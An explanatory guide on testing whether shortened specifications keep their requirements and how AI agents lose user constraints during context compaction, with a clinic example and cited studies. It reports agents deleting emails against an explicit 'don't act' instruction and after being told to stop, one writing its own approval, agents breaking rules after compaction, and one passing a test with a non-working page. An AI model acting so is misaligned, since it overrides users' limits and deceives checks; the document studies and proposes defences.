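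Two clinicians reviewed the program's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one confirmed 56.4% of the suggestions as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model judged the importance of the sentences instead, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. The review didn't measure how many omissions the program missed. Neither clinician confirmed the other 43.6% of the program's suggestions, so a reader would have to sort through many false alarms.

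Learning from past summaries has the same weakness as counting the receptionists' votes, because a rule that people usually leave out will look unimportant. The clinic's judge doesn't need to predict importance, because the manager has already weighted her requirements. It checks whether each one is missing or has become vaguer, and can write the note from the results.

Comparing two short versions can't replace this check, because the comparison doesn't show what both leave out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes an interface that shows two summaries of a witness's testimony side by side. It marks the facts that only one summary contains and lists those missing from both, with their sources. Without such a list, a comparison of versions A and B would not reveal that both omit the weekly report (R6) and the logo (R7).

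### What a judge should look for

A judge can check the disclosure of losses by asking four questions:

1. Does the note name the subject of every dropped requirement? A category is enough if a reader can recognise when it applies. "Language" works for R5, but "some details" could mean anything.
2. Does each subject have a pointer to the dropped passage that the intended reader can follow? A requirement number works for a nurse with access to the specification, and a file path works for an agent that can open the file, including one that has saved its full history.
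3. Is there a warning beside every rule that has lost part of its meaning? If the short version keeps "Let patients confirm or cancel by reply" from R2, a reader needs to know that the original also covers rebooking.
4. If a hard requirement doesn't fit, has the summariser asked the author what to do?

Warnings should appear only where something has changed. The European Union doesn't allow a prospectus to list generic risks or risks that serve only as disclaimers, and a short version should follow a similar rule. If every line carries "simplified, see original", a nurse can't tell which rule she needs to check.

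A better note can settle every question except the last, which the manager has to decide. A drug manufacturer that wants an exception to the labelling rules has to apply to the FDA in writing, and the FDA has to grant or refuse it in writing. The clinic should likewise keep a record of the manager's answer, so that anyone who later finds a rule missing can see whether she agreed to leave it out.

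## Testing the short version by working from it

The judge can test the short version before a nurse or an AI agent has to work from it. Someone who has never seen the full specification does a task using only the short version, and the judge compares the result with what the full specification would have produced. The clinic's manager knows the original too well to be the test subject, and an AI agent needs a fresh session without the original in its context.

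The test that takes the least effort is to have the worker answer a list of questions. It takes more effort to put the worker in a situation where a particular requirement matters and record the decision. The test that takes the most effort is to have the worker do the whole job, so that the judge can check the result against the original requirements.

### Answering the same questions from both texts

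In *LongSumEval* (2026), a model writes questions about a long document, ranks them by importance and tries to answer them from the summary. Coverage is the share of questions that the summary can answer. Version C of the clinic's specification would count as covering a question about cancellations because it gives a clear answer, even though that answer is wrong.

Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, therefore compare the answers too. Working at Amazon Web Services, they check whether a written specification describes what an existing program does. A model reads the program's code and writes questions with reference answers. In a separate call, a model answers each question from the specification alone, and in another, a model compares the two answers. The answers may agree, the specification may contradict the code, or the specification may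 not contain the answer. Fidelity is the share of questions on which the answers agree.

At the clinic, the full specification takes the place of the code. Version B matches the specification on what happens when a patient never replies, version C contradicts it, and version A doesn't cover that case.

The main experiment used 911 questions about 15 programs from a public credit-card application. The initial specifications agreed with the code on 58.7% of the questions, with 120 contradictions and 256 gaps. A model then revised the specifications seven times, guided by failures on other questions. Agreement rose to 88.5%, with 46 contradictions and 59 gaps. The reviser never saw the 911 test questions. The clinic should also withhold its questions from the summariser, or the summariser may preserve the answers to those questions and little else.

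On a larger private system, rewriting the specification at a more abstract level cut agreement from 85.7% to 42.6%, mostly because of gaps. Of the team's results, this is the closest to a test of shortening.

The scores depend on fallible AI judges. An expert found 93 of 120 verdicts on the initial specifications correct, and 109 of 120 on the final ones. The comparing model also tolerates some lost detail, so it may accept "the program checks the limit" when the reference answer gives the exact limit. Similarly, "keep message logs" could pass for R9 without the seven years. The scores also depend on how the questions are phrased. For the same 90 facts, agreement was 22.2% when a fixed template phrased the questions and 44.4% when a model put them in business language. Erata and colleagues have not yet tested whether the revised specifications lead to better software.

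The questions should never come from the text under test. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) took 45 questions about program code from the code's separate test files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 27 correctly from the code, but only four from summaries about 15% as long. Summaries by a small model and a leading one scored the same. In an earlier exploratory run that drew its questions from the scored text, the code scored 100%.

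Even a fair question reminds the agent of the subject being tested. An agent asked whether it may name a department will probably think about privacy, but a patient's text message won't contain that hint.

### Comparing decisions

In a decision test, the worker has to notice which rule applies. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two models judged whether company documents were good, neutral or bad news for investors. The models read management's discussion of results in 300 quarterly filings and transcripts of 297 earnings calls, first in full and then as summaries about 4% as long.

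When GPT-5.4-mini wrote the summaries, the decision changed for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. The decision also changed for 7.0% of the filings and 5.7% of the calls when the models reread the full text, so some of the changes were due to chance rather than the summaries.

Lost caveats and comparisons were one likely cause of the changed decisions. Caveats and comparisons made up 25% of the filings' content but only 9% of the summaries'. Adding the missing ones back restored the original decision in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% when the same number of other facts was added instead. These additions put the summaries over the length limit, but prompting for caveats and comparisons within the limit also lowered the share of changed decisions, to 21.2%.

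The study measured whether investment decisions stayed the same, but the original decisions may have been poor. This matters less for a specification, because the manager's rules define the right decision.

A judge who runs each situation several times can also detect smaller shifts. If *p*(*a*) is the share of runs in which the worker takes action *a*, the distance between the two texts is

½ Σ |*p*ₛₕₒᵣₜ(*a*) − *p*_full(*a*)|, summed over all actions.

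Suppose a patient hasn't replied to her reminder. With the full specification, the agent keeps her appointment in all 24 runs. With the short version, it keeps the appointment in 18 runs and cancels it in six. The distance is ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, even though keeping the appointment is the most common decision with both versions.

In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this measure, corrected for chance, to agents that summarise their own history. They sampled 24 next actions at each decision point and compared them with the actions of an agent that had the full history. The distance was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary followed by the full text of recent events, 0.233 when a new summary included those events, and 0.289 when the agent didn't get them at all. By this measure, the new summary preserved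 only about 40% of the benefit of keeping the recent events in full.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

In ordinary compaction, the agent stops work until the summary is ready, then continues from it. If the summary is wrong, the later steps are consistent with the error, so they can't reveal it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent continue with its full context while a model writes the summary. The agent usually takes two to four more steps in that time.

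An AI judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints those steps relied on and whether it supports the same plan. If the summary scores below 7 out of 10, the program repairs it before the agent switches to it. In one of the team's examples of ordinary compaction, a user wanted an agent to remove a function from one file and leave it in another. The summary contained an instruction to remove it everywhere, and the agent broke the program. An agent with the full context would have left the second file alone and started testing, and those steps would have exposed the error in the summary.

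The team tested two models on coding and web research, with three compaction thresholds for each combination. Slipstream raised the success rate in all 12 settings, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in a coding test, where the rate rose from 20.4% to 29.2%. Writing summaries in the background without the judge made little difference to accuracy, so the gains seem to come from the judge's check. Omissions caused about 90% of the failures that the team found in ordinary compaction.

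The models had 9 and 36 billion parameters, and some tests triggered compaction at 4,000 tokens, so the gains may be different for a leading model with a large context window. A more basic limit is that the judge checks only the agent's next few steps. In the team's tests, 88% to 100% of the errors that affected the agent's behaviour first did so within three steps, but this count leaves out errors that never had a chance to affect it. If the clinic's agent compacts its context on Monday and no patient leaves a reminder unanswered until Thursday, its next few steps won't reveal that R4 is missing.

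### Rebuilding from the short version

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) had agents at Meta rebuild software from specifications. They started with 72 code changes that developers had made with an AI assistant. For each change, a model read the finished code and the developer's conversation with the assistant, then wrote a specification. A fresh agent received only this specification and the code from before the change, and tried to make the change again.

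The rebuilt code could earn up to 6 points:

score = 3 × share of tests passed + 2 × share of conditions met + 1 if it fits the developer's intent overall.

The conditions described what the software should do, and a model extracted them independently of the specification under test. The 68 changes with complete results had a mean score of 5.06, although only 54.4% passed all three checks. The mean was 4.23 when the agents worked from the descriptions developers had written for code reviewers.

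The extracted specifications were more than three times as long as those descriptions, which could explain part of the gap. Paltenghi and Chandra also tried a shorter and a more detailed kind.

| Text given to the agent | Average length in characters | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's description | 2,129 | 4.23 |
| Short extracted specification | 2,117 | 4.81 |
| Standard extracted specification | 6,960 | 5.06 |
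| Detailed extracted specification | 11,836 | 5.55 |

At nearly equal length, the extracted specification still scores almost 0.6 points higher, so length probably accounts for less than a third of the original gap. But the developers were writing for reviewers who could see the code, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done writing instructions for a rebuild. The detailed specifications also copied 62.6% of the distinctive names and values in the finished code, which makes their higher score less impressive.

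The mean rose to 5.74 after up to three rounds of revision, but this figure is inflated because the reviser saw which conditions the rebuilt code had failed, the next attempt was graded on those same conditions, and the team kept the best result for each change. All the steps used the same model, so a weaker agent might need more detail.

The agents could see the rest of the project's code, so the specifications could leave out whatever the agents could learn from it. The extraction prompt asked for "undiscoverable facts", such as thresholds and outside names that an agent couldn't work out for itself. A summariser at the clinic could save space in the same way. The agent can see in the appointment system when a patient is due, but it can't find out there that it must keep message logs for seven years.

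### Faults that appear only in use

One change in AfterVibe concerned a tool for deleting old records. The developer's description explained the main idea, which was to scan for existing records first and delete only those. A judge comparing texts could easily have counted that requirement as kept. But the agent that worked from the description failed both tests and met three of the 12 conditions, for a score of 0.5, while the agent with the extracted specification scored 6. The description didn't say that the tool should count failed reads separately from failed deletions. It also didn't name a component that the new code needed, so the rebuilt program wouldn't compile.

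The clinic's weekly report (R6) could fail in the same way. If the full text names the recipient but the short version has only "Send a weekly report of missed appointments," the agent won't know who should receive the report, even though the instruction looks complete.

Testing a short version by working from it can still miss something lost in the shortening. In *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), one test checked only whether three phrases appeared on a web page. An agent built a page that had those phrases but no working features, and it passed.

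The worker may also make up for missing information by looking it up. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, cut an agent's context to a fifth of its length in a planning task. GPT-5.5 completed 80% of tasks with the full context and 85% with the short one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but its average number of look-ups rose from 21.0 to 63.9. In a second environment, the same kind of cut caused no such increase. If the clinic's agent can open the full specification or ask the receptionist, the judge should count how often it does either.

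Other losses remain hidden because the test never includes a case where the missing rule applies, as with R4 when every patient replies. An agent without R10 may still open with a friendly greeting, because most chatbots do. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that instruction files didn't significantly improve coding agents' success at their tasks, although the agents followed the instructions well. Success at the main task is therefore poor evidence that the worker received all the rules.

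### Controls and tempting situations

To find out what the short version contributes, the judge needs two controls. In one, the worker gets the full specification. In the other, it gets no specification, only a line such as "Remind patients of their appointments." The worker, the situations and the scoring must be the same in every test.

Each hard requirement also needs situations that tempt the worker to break it. For R4, a patient could stay silent while three people on the waiting list ask for her slot, or she could write that she might not be able to come. Someone should write these situations from the full specification before seeing any short version.

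Suppose the clinic tests version A in three situations and runs each situation 30 times with each text. These invented results show in how many runs the agent broke the rule.

| Situation | Breach | Full specification | Version A | Job description only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient is silent and others want her slot | Cancels (R4) | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| A stranger asks about a patient's illness | Names it (R3) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
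| A patient switches to Polish | Replies in English (R5) | 14 | 15 | 16 |

For R4, the agent does hardly better with version A than with no specification, so the shortening lost the rule. The question from a stranger is too easy to test R3, because the agent protects the patient even without the rule. A better test would have the patient herself ask which department to go to, since a helpful agent would tend to tell her. The results for R5 don't count against version A, which contains the rule word for word. The agent often ignores R5 even with the full specification, so the manager can't fix this with better shortening.

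Paltenghi and Chandra found a similar weakness in some of their own tests. They ran the tests on the code from before each change, when the new behaviour didn't exist yet, and the tests still passed for 58% of the changes. The separately extracted conditions never passed on the old code. A test that the worker can pass without the specification can't show whether the short version kept the right content.

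Conversations that give the agent a reason to break a rule test the short version better than ordinary ones do. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 100 gives the agent a reason to cancel without confirmation, and version A's agent does so in 40% of those cases. It will then break R4 in 0.4% of all conversations, so version A has a 67% chance (0.996¹⁰⁰) of passing a test of 100 ordinary conversations without a breach.

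### How many repetitions are enough

Results vary from run to run. When Sam-Bodden repeated a coding test with identical prompts and the model's randomness setting at zero, the outcome changed for six of 70 tasks. Running a test once with each version of the specification therefore can't establish a small difference between them.

If a worker fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of no failures in *n* runs falls to 5%:

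(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well for more than 30 trials.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

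After a hundred clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be about 3%. If the clinic sends 12,000 reminders a year and one patient in 100 creates the tempting situation, that could mean three or four wrongly cancelled appointments a year. The manager has to decide whether to accept this or pay for more runs.

Finding out whether a rule is missing altogether takes far fewer runs. If agents without R4 cancel 40% of the time, they would produce six clean runs in a row less than 5% of the time. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly argues that the value of a safety test depends on how differently safe and unsafe systems behave in it. If an unsafe system fails 90% of the time and a safe one 10%, the safe one is nine times as likely to produce a clean run. A situation that makes both fail equally often provides no evidence, however many times the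 judge repeats it.

The runs also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task often aren't. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) looked for passing results that would become failures under stricter conditions and found none. Its upper bound on the rate of such reversals was 4.95% if every relevant result was treated as independent, but 11.29% if only the 25 tasks behind those results were.

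An AI summariser makes this harder because it may write a different text each time. If the clinic will use one fixed short version, the judge can run that text 100 times. If the agent will keep summarising its own instructions, the judge has to test the summariser, and 100 runs from one summary count as a single trial of whether the summariser keeps R4. Ten summaries with ten runs each give only ten trials, which leaves an upper bound of 26%. It is better to generate 100 summaries and run each once in the R4 situation.

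Those 100 runs don't test R3, which needs its own situation and its own repetitions. Agreement between runs doesn't prove success either. When two agents in AfterVibe failed with the same specification, their code was nearly as similar as that of two agents that succeeded, so a gap in the text can lead every worker to the same mistake. If even one run breaks a hard requirement, the judge should check that run's summary for the requirement before calculating any rate, because a summary that omits it is unacceptable.

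## What AI agents lose when they summarise their own instructions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway. She sent it several messages from her phone telling it to stop, then ran to the computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident.

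*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox without trouble, which she later called a "rookie mistake". Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and she concluded that the agent's summary of its earlier context had left out the instruction. Her diagnosis doesn't explain why the agent also carried on after she wrote "Stop don't do anything", because she sent that message after the summary was made.

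### The inbox experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with 460 test emails and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". Its delete function had no approval step, so only the instruction prevented it from deleting emails. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it and continued from the summary. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or something similar, which didn't authorise any deletions.

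| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The 100 sessions came from only 20 runs, each of which the team continued with five different phrases, so there were only 20 summaries. Five of them kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that continued without the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 that continued with it (8%). It deleted no emails before compaction, but that result also comes from 20 runs, so the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is 14%.

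Agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions where the instruction was restated. In one, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time. Besides losing the instruction, a summary can change the agent's goal. One summary redescribed the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, which Yue's kind of instruction forbids. The experiment didn't include agents that kept their full history past 100,000 tokens, so the length of the job may have caused some of the deletions.

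### How compaction works

UK AISI's *Compaction*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a typical version:

1. The program tracks how many tokens the model is reading. By default, compaction starts at 90% of the context window.
2. The program asks a model for a summary. The standard prompt requests the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve.
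3. The summary replaces the conversation. System messages, which hold the standing instructions from whoever set up the agent, stay unchanged, and so does the original input.
4. Work continues until the context fills up again, and the program then summarises what has happened since the last summary.

Summarisation prompts vary between programs, and Wang and colleagues compared two. Anthropic's prompt tells the model to include anything helpful for continuing the task, such as the state, next steps and lessons learned. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has seven fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences. The inbox experiment used the Pi prompt, and 15 of the 20 summaries lost the instruction even though it belonged under that heading.

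Some programs also summarise the previous summary along with everything that came after it. If one summary drops a rule, the rule stays lost unless somebody restates it or the agent finds it elsewhere. If a rule survives each round with probability *q*, independently of the other rounds, it survives *n* rounds with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.95, that is 81% after four rounds and 15% after 37.

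Coding agents can realistically go through that many rounds. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* examined 8,058 sessions with Claude and Codex. Only 8.8% included a compaction, but those averaged 3.5 each, and the top 1% of the Codex sessions that compacted did so at least 37 times. About 79% of compactions came in the middle of the agent's work, after a tool result rather than a message from the user, so the user often has no natural moment to repeat an instruction. The analysis counted a compaction only when the context shrank by at least 64,000 tokens, so it would miss compactions in agents with small contexts.

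### Measuring what survives

Wang and colleagues call instructions like Yue's "side constraints". These are a user's instructions about how to do a task, or what not to do, that still apply in later steps. Removing one changes which behaviour is acceptable but not the goal of the task. The researchers distinguish five types.

| Type | What it limits | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails but never send them |
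| Information | What the agent may reveal or pass on | Never include the user's name |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Use metric measurements |
| Output | The form of the answer | Reply only in bullet points |

At the clinic, the rule against cancelling without confirmation (R4) is an action constraint, and the privacy rule (R3) is an information constraint.

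For the main tests, the team planted one of 15 constraints in the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. The histories came from chats, agents using tools, and long research tasks. Retention is the share of summaries that still state the constraint. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary did, and its judgments matched a person's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

Compliance is the share of cases in which a model then behaves as the constraint requires. If the constraint is to draft emails but never send them, the next request is to email somebody, and the model chooses between showing a draft and sending the message. Models choose the compliant answer about half the time even without the constraint, so the team also calculated effective retention:

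effective retention = (*c*_compacted − *c*_without) / (*c*_restated − *c*_without).

Here *c*_compacted is compliance after compaction, *c*_without is compliance with a full history that never contained the constraint, and *c*_restated is compliance when the constraint comes right after the summary. When gpt-oss-120b summarised the tool-using histories with Anthropic's prompt, the three rates were 58.5%, 46.1% and 98.3%:

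(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 = 0.24.

The summary therefore preserved about a quarter of the constraint's possible effect. However, much of the effect had already been lost before summarisation. Models easily neglect an instruction 100,000 tokens back, and even with the full history, compliance was only 65.1%, or 0.36 on the same scale.

Compaction accounted for more of the loss when the model could write freely and call tools instead of choosing between two answers. On the six constraints the team tested this way, the full history preserved 63% of the possible effect, while the summary preserved about 6%.

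### What the 17% average contains

The eight methods, each tested on the three kinds of history, kept an average of 17% of the planted constraints. Two methods, one that keeps only the last five turns and one that deletes individual words, kept almost nothing. Four combinations of open-weight models and prompts averaged 9%. GPT-5.4-mini, tested with two prompts and longer histories, averaged 50%. Its results ranged from 7% on the chats to 98% on the research tasks, both with the Pi prompt. The 17% average therefore depends heavily on which methods the team chose and is of little use for judging any particular agent.

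A constraint's position also made a large difference. These are the shares that gpt-oss-120b kept from tool-using histories with the Pi prompt:

| Length of history | Constraint in first user message | In the middle | In the last user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 36% | 57% | 80% |
| 50,000 tokens | 59% | 70% | 81% |

The request for a summary comes after the history, so instructions given at the start of a long job are farthest from it and most likely to be lost. Shortening the history brings early constraints closer to the request but hardly moves late ones, and it helps the early ones more.

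Emphasis helped less. With Anthropic's prompt, the same model kept 9% of plainly worded constraints. Calling the constraint important raised this to 22%, adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 19%, and doing both raised it to 24%. In a separate test, repeating a constraint helped a lot up to about ten repetitions and hardly at all after 30. The clinic's manager could write "IMPORTANT" in front of R4, but she shouldn't rely on it.

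### High scores without the rules

An agent can lose its rules and still do well on its task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested this with long jobs in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The jobs included replicating papers from PaperBench, rebuilding programs from scratch, and training small language models. The team started compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, so some runs compacted much more often than others.

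Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same across compaction thresholds. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the papers with the lowest threshold and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely filled enough context to compact, so its steady scores are weak evidence of how compaction affects it.

The rebuilding tasks came with three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. Although the summarisation prompt asked for constraints that should persist, summaries had lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules at the first compaction, 1.93 by the tenth and 2.65 by the thirtieth.

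| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Part of the rise over successive compactions may come from the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, Opus compacted about five times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and Codex about 28 times, so the later summaries came mostly from the two models that lose more.

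Even so, the losses grew more slowly than the simple formula predicts. The first summaries kept 69% of the rules. If every round had kept 69% of what remained, under 3% of the rules would have survived ten rounds, but about 36% did. A rule that survives the first summary evidently has a better-than-average chance of surviving the next.

The same paper also covers 44 real coding sessions in which users had steered the agent as it worked. A language model listed 269 constraints that were still in force at a compaction, and each was then checked against the next summary. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost 6.2% of the feature requirements, such as a button the program must have, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as leaving a particular file alone. A judge from another company put the overall loss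 at 24.5% instead of 19%, with the same gap between features and the other two types.

### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

The two figures measure different things. More than a third of the 269 constraints were feature requirements, which describe the goal and so fall outside Wang and colleagues' definition. The fairer comparison is with the process instructions and exclusions, about 64% of which survived.

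The planted constraints were also harder to keep. A demand for metric units looks like a stray remark when it comes at the start of 100,000 tokens of unrelated work. In the chat setting, the team joined an average of 128 conversations to reach the required length. The coding users, by contrast, gave instructions about the work in progress when they became relevant.

Natural instructions alone don't explain the gap, though. Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people wrote in real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Those tests used small or open-weight models, whereas the 44 sessions came from Claude Code. The difference between 9% for the open-weight models and 50% for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that the choice of summarising model matters a great deal.

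The difference between the two studies' checks may have widened the gap. The coding study counted a constraint as kept if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues' judge looked for a stated instruction. A language model also compiled the list of 269 constraints, under a prompt that favoured precision over quantity. If it missed the same casual remarks that summarisers miss, the 81% is too high. Planting the constraints avoids this problem because the researchers know exactly which ones the summary should contain.

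Neither figure gives a judge at the clinic a usable estimate, because the result can range from almost nothing to almost everything depending on the agent's model, prompt and type of work.

### Whether agents break the rules they have lost

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested what happens when an agent faces a forbidden request soon after compaction. Seven models each received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history, none of them complied. After one compaction, they complied in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they were given no rule.

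In a sample of 81 runs, three AI judges voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. One judge answered "dropped" every time, so a rule counted as kept only if both of the others said it was. The agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it was judged kept, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 runs where it was judged dropped.

The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. Three agents broke organisational rules in 7% to 13% of runs when the model GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, and in 33% to 93% when DeepSeek's model wrote them. Shorter summaries also did worse. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

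Compaction raised violations of an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points. Violations of general safety norms rose by only 6 points, because models tend to refuse unsafe requests anyway. An agent that loses R3 may still withhold a diagnosis from a stranger, but it has much less reason to guess that this clinic requires explicit confirmation before a cancellation.

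In ordinary work, the link between dropping a rule and breaking it is harder to see. On the rebuilding tasks, agents went on to break 0.6% of the rules that a summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept, counting up to the next compaction. In the real coding sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped constraints that came up again and 19% of the kept ones. Either difference could be due to chance. Of the 12 Opus runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any compaction, so a summary can't have caused those violations.

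These results are compatible with Chen's because he asked for the forbidden action in every run, while half of the constraints lost in the coding sessions never became relevant again.

### Continuing and continuing correctly

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that this pattern arises because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. An agent can't continue if it forgets which program it is building, but it can if it forgets that it mustn't use the internet, and the work may even be easier.

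The summarisation prompts fit this account, since most of their instructions are about progress and next steps. The difference between feature requirements and exclusions fits it too. The agent's own files also help to explain why scores stay high. After a compaction, the agent can reread its code and work out what it was building, but the code won't usually contain the rule against copying.

But other findings suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Moving a constraint from the start of the history to the end more than doubled its chance of survival, although the task needed it no more than before. Preferences such as metric units tended to survive better than process instructions, though neither is needed to continue the task. Users and agents may also mention features more often, and repetition helps a constraint survive. To separate these explanations, a researcher could plant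 the same sentence in the same place and change only whether the next step depends on it.

An agent may sometimes leave a rule out of its summary because it is already breaking that rule. For example, an agent that is downloading the original program has little incentive to write that downloads are forbidden. A judge who finds a rule missing should therefore check what the agent did before the compaction as well as after it.

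### Comparing the remedies

The studies tested five ways to protect instructions, with different models and measures, so the results don't form a ranking.

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the rule after compaction | Sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 | Someone has to know that a compaction happened |
| Ask the summariser to keep constraints | In chats, retention rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another | Most constraints still disappear |
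| Keep a separate register | 90% to 95% kept, with 93% to 96% compliance | It covers only what users write in their messages |
| Copy the rules word for word | No violations by any of seven models | Someone has to be able to quote the rule |
| Save the full history to a file | No improvement in task scores | The agent has to know what to look for |

Wang and colleagues built the register by having a small model check each user message, as it arrived, for instructions that would clearly still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. The model wrote each such instruction as one sentence and added it to a list, which the program attached to the end of every summary. Reading 257 user messages took about 13 seconds.

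The planted constraints in this test all began with "For the rest of this session", which made them easy to recognise. Yue's instruction might have failed the question about unrelated topics, because it concerned a single task. The procedure also never removes entries from the list, so the instruction to wait would have stayed there even if she had later told the agent to go ahead. Even in the published results, action constraints, which stop an agent from deleting or sending things, had the lowest retention, at 88%.

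Copying the rules avoids the risk of a bad paraphrase. In Chen's version, the program puts the original rule back after each compaction, which takes about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full history. The typed retention tested by Zerhoudi and colleagues uses the same principle. They also warn that a lead agent that summarises its instructions before delegating passes any losses on to the other agents.

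Several agents already copy some of their instructions. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains a coding agent to choose when to compact, and always keeps the original task text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads a project's main instruction file, but rules for particular folders or file types go into the conversation, where compaction summarises them with everything else. Whoever writes a rule needs to know where it will end up. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how to keep recent turns word for word and replace the standard summarisation prompt.

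Saving the history to a file loses nothing in principle, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 with this method, and the other models' scores didn't improve. The team measured only task scores here, so it's unclear whether the method would help with rules.

A model can break a rule even when the rule is still in its context. In the tests with two possible answers, restating the constraint right after the summary raised compliance to between 94% and nearly 100%. In the inbox test, 13% of sessions still ended in deletions, possibly because the agent kept working long after the reminder, while the model in the two-answer tests answered a single question straight away.

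A stronger safeguard is available for actions that software can check. Anthropic describes instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration. It recommends a hook, a small program that runs before an action, when the action must be blocked whatever the model decides. The clinic's booking system could refuse any cancellation without a recorded confirmation from the patient, so R4 would hold even if every summary omitted it. R3 is harder to enforce this way because a program would have to recognise a diagnosis or department in any wording.

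### An agent with a long requirements document

A requirements document is usually stored in a file, so it survives compaction, but the agent may not reopen it at the right time. After a compaction, Claude Code rereads up to five of the files it has used, choosing the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, the agent gets only its location. A long specification that nobody has edited that day is likely to be both too old to be chosen and too long to be reread in full. The register wouldn't help, because it draws on the user's messages, not the files the agent opens.

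The hard requirements should therefore go into text that the agent's software reloads unchanged. That text should also include an instruction to reread the full document after every compaction and again before declaring the job finished.

This advice goes beyond what the experiments tested. They tracked one constraint at a time, three rules, or about six constraints per session. None followed a document with hundreds of requirements through repeated compactions. Copying 200 rules at 47 tokens each would take 9,400 tokens, more than ten times the length of the average summary in Wang and colleagues' tests. That many rules might also overload the model, as in the experiments with simultaneous instructions.

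A summary that kept 81% of the clinic's requirements would lose about two of the ten, and the measurements suggest that prohibitions are at greater risk than features. If R3 and R4 each had the 36.8% risk of loss found for exclusions, and the losses were independent, both would survive a single compaction only 40% of the time. That rate comes from coding sessions, which involve a different kind of text, so the calculation shows how serious the problem could be rather than how often it would occur.

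Newer models may well do better. Opus 4.6 lost far fewer rules than the two GPT models, and these studies didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. A team can test its own agent by giving it the real document, forcing as many compactions as a typical job would involve (Claude Code, for example, has a command for this), and looking for each requirement in the last summary and in whatever text the software reloads with it.
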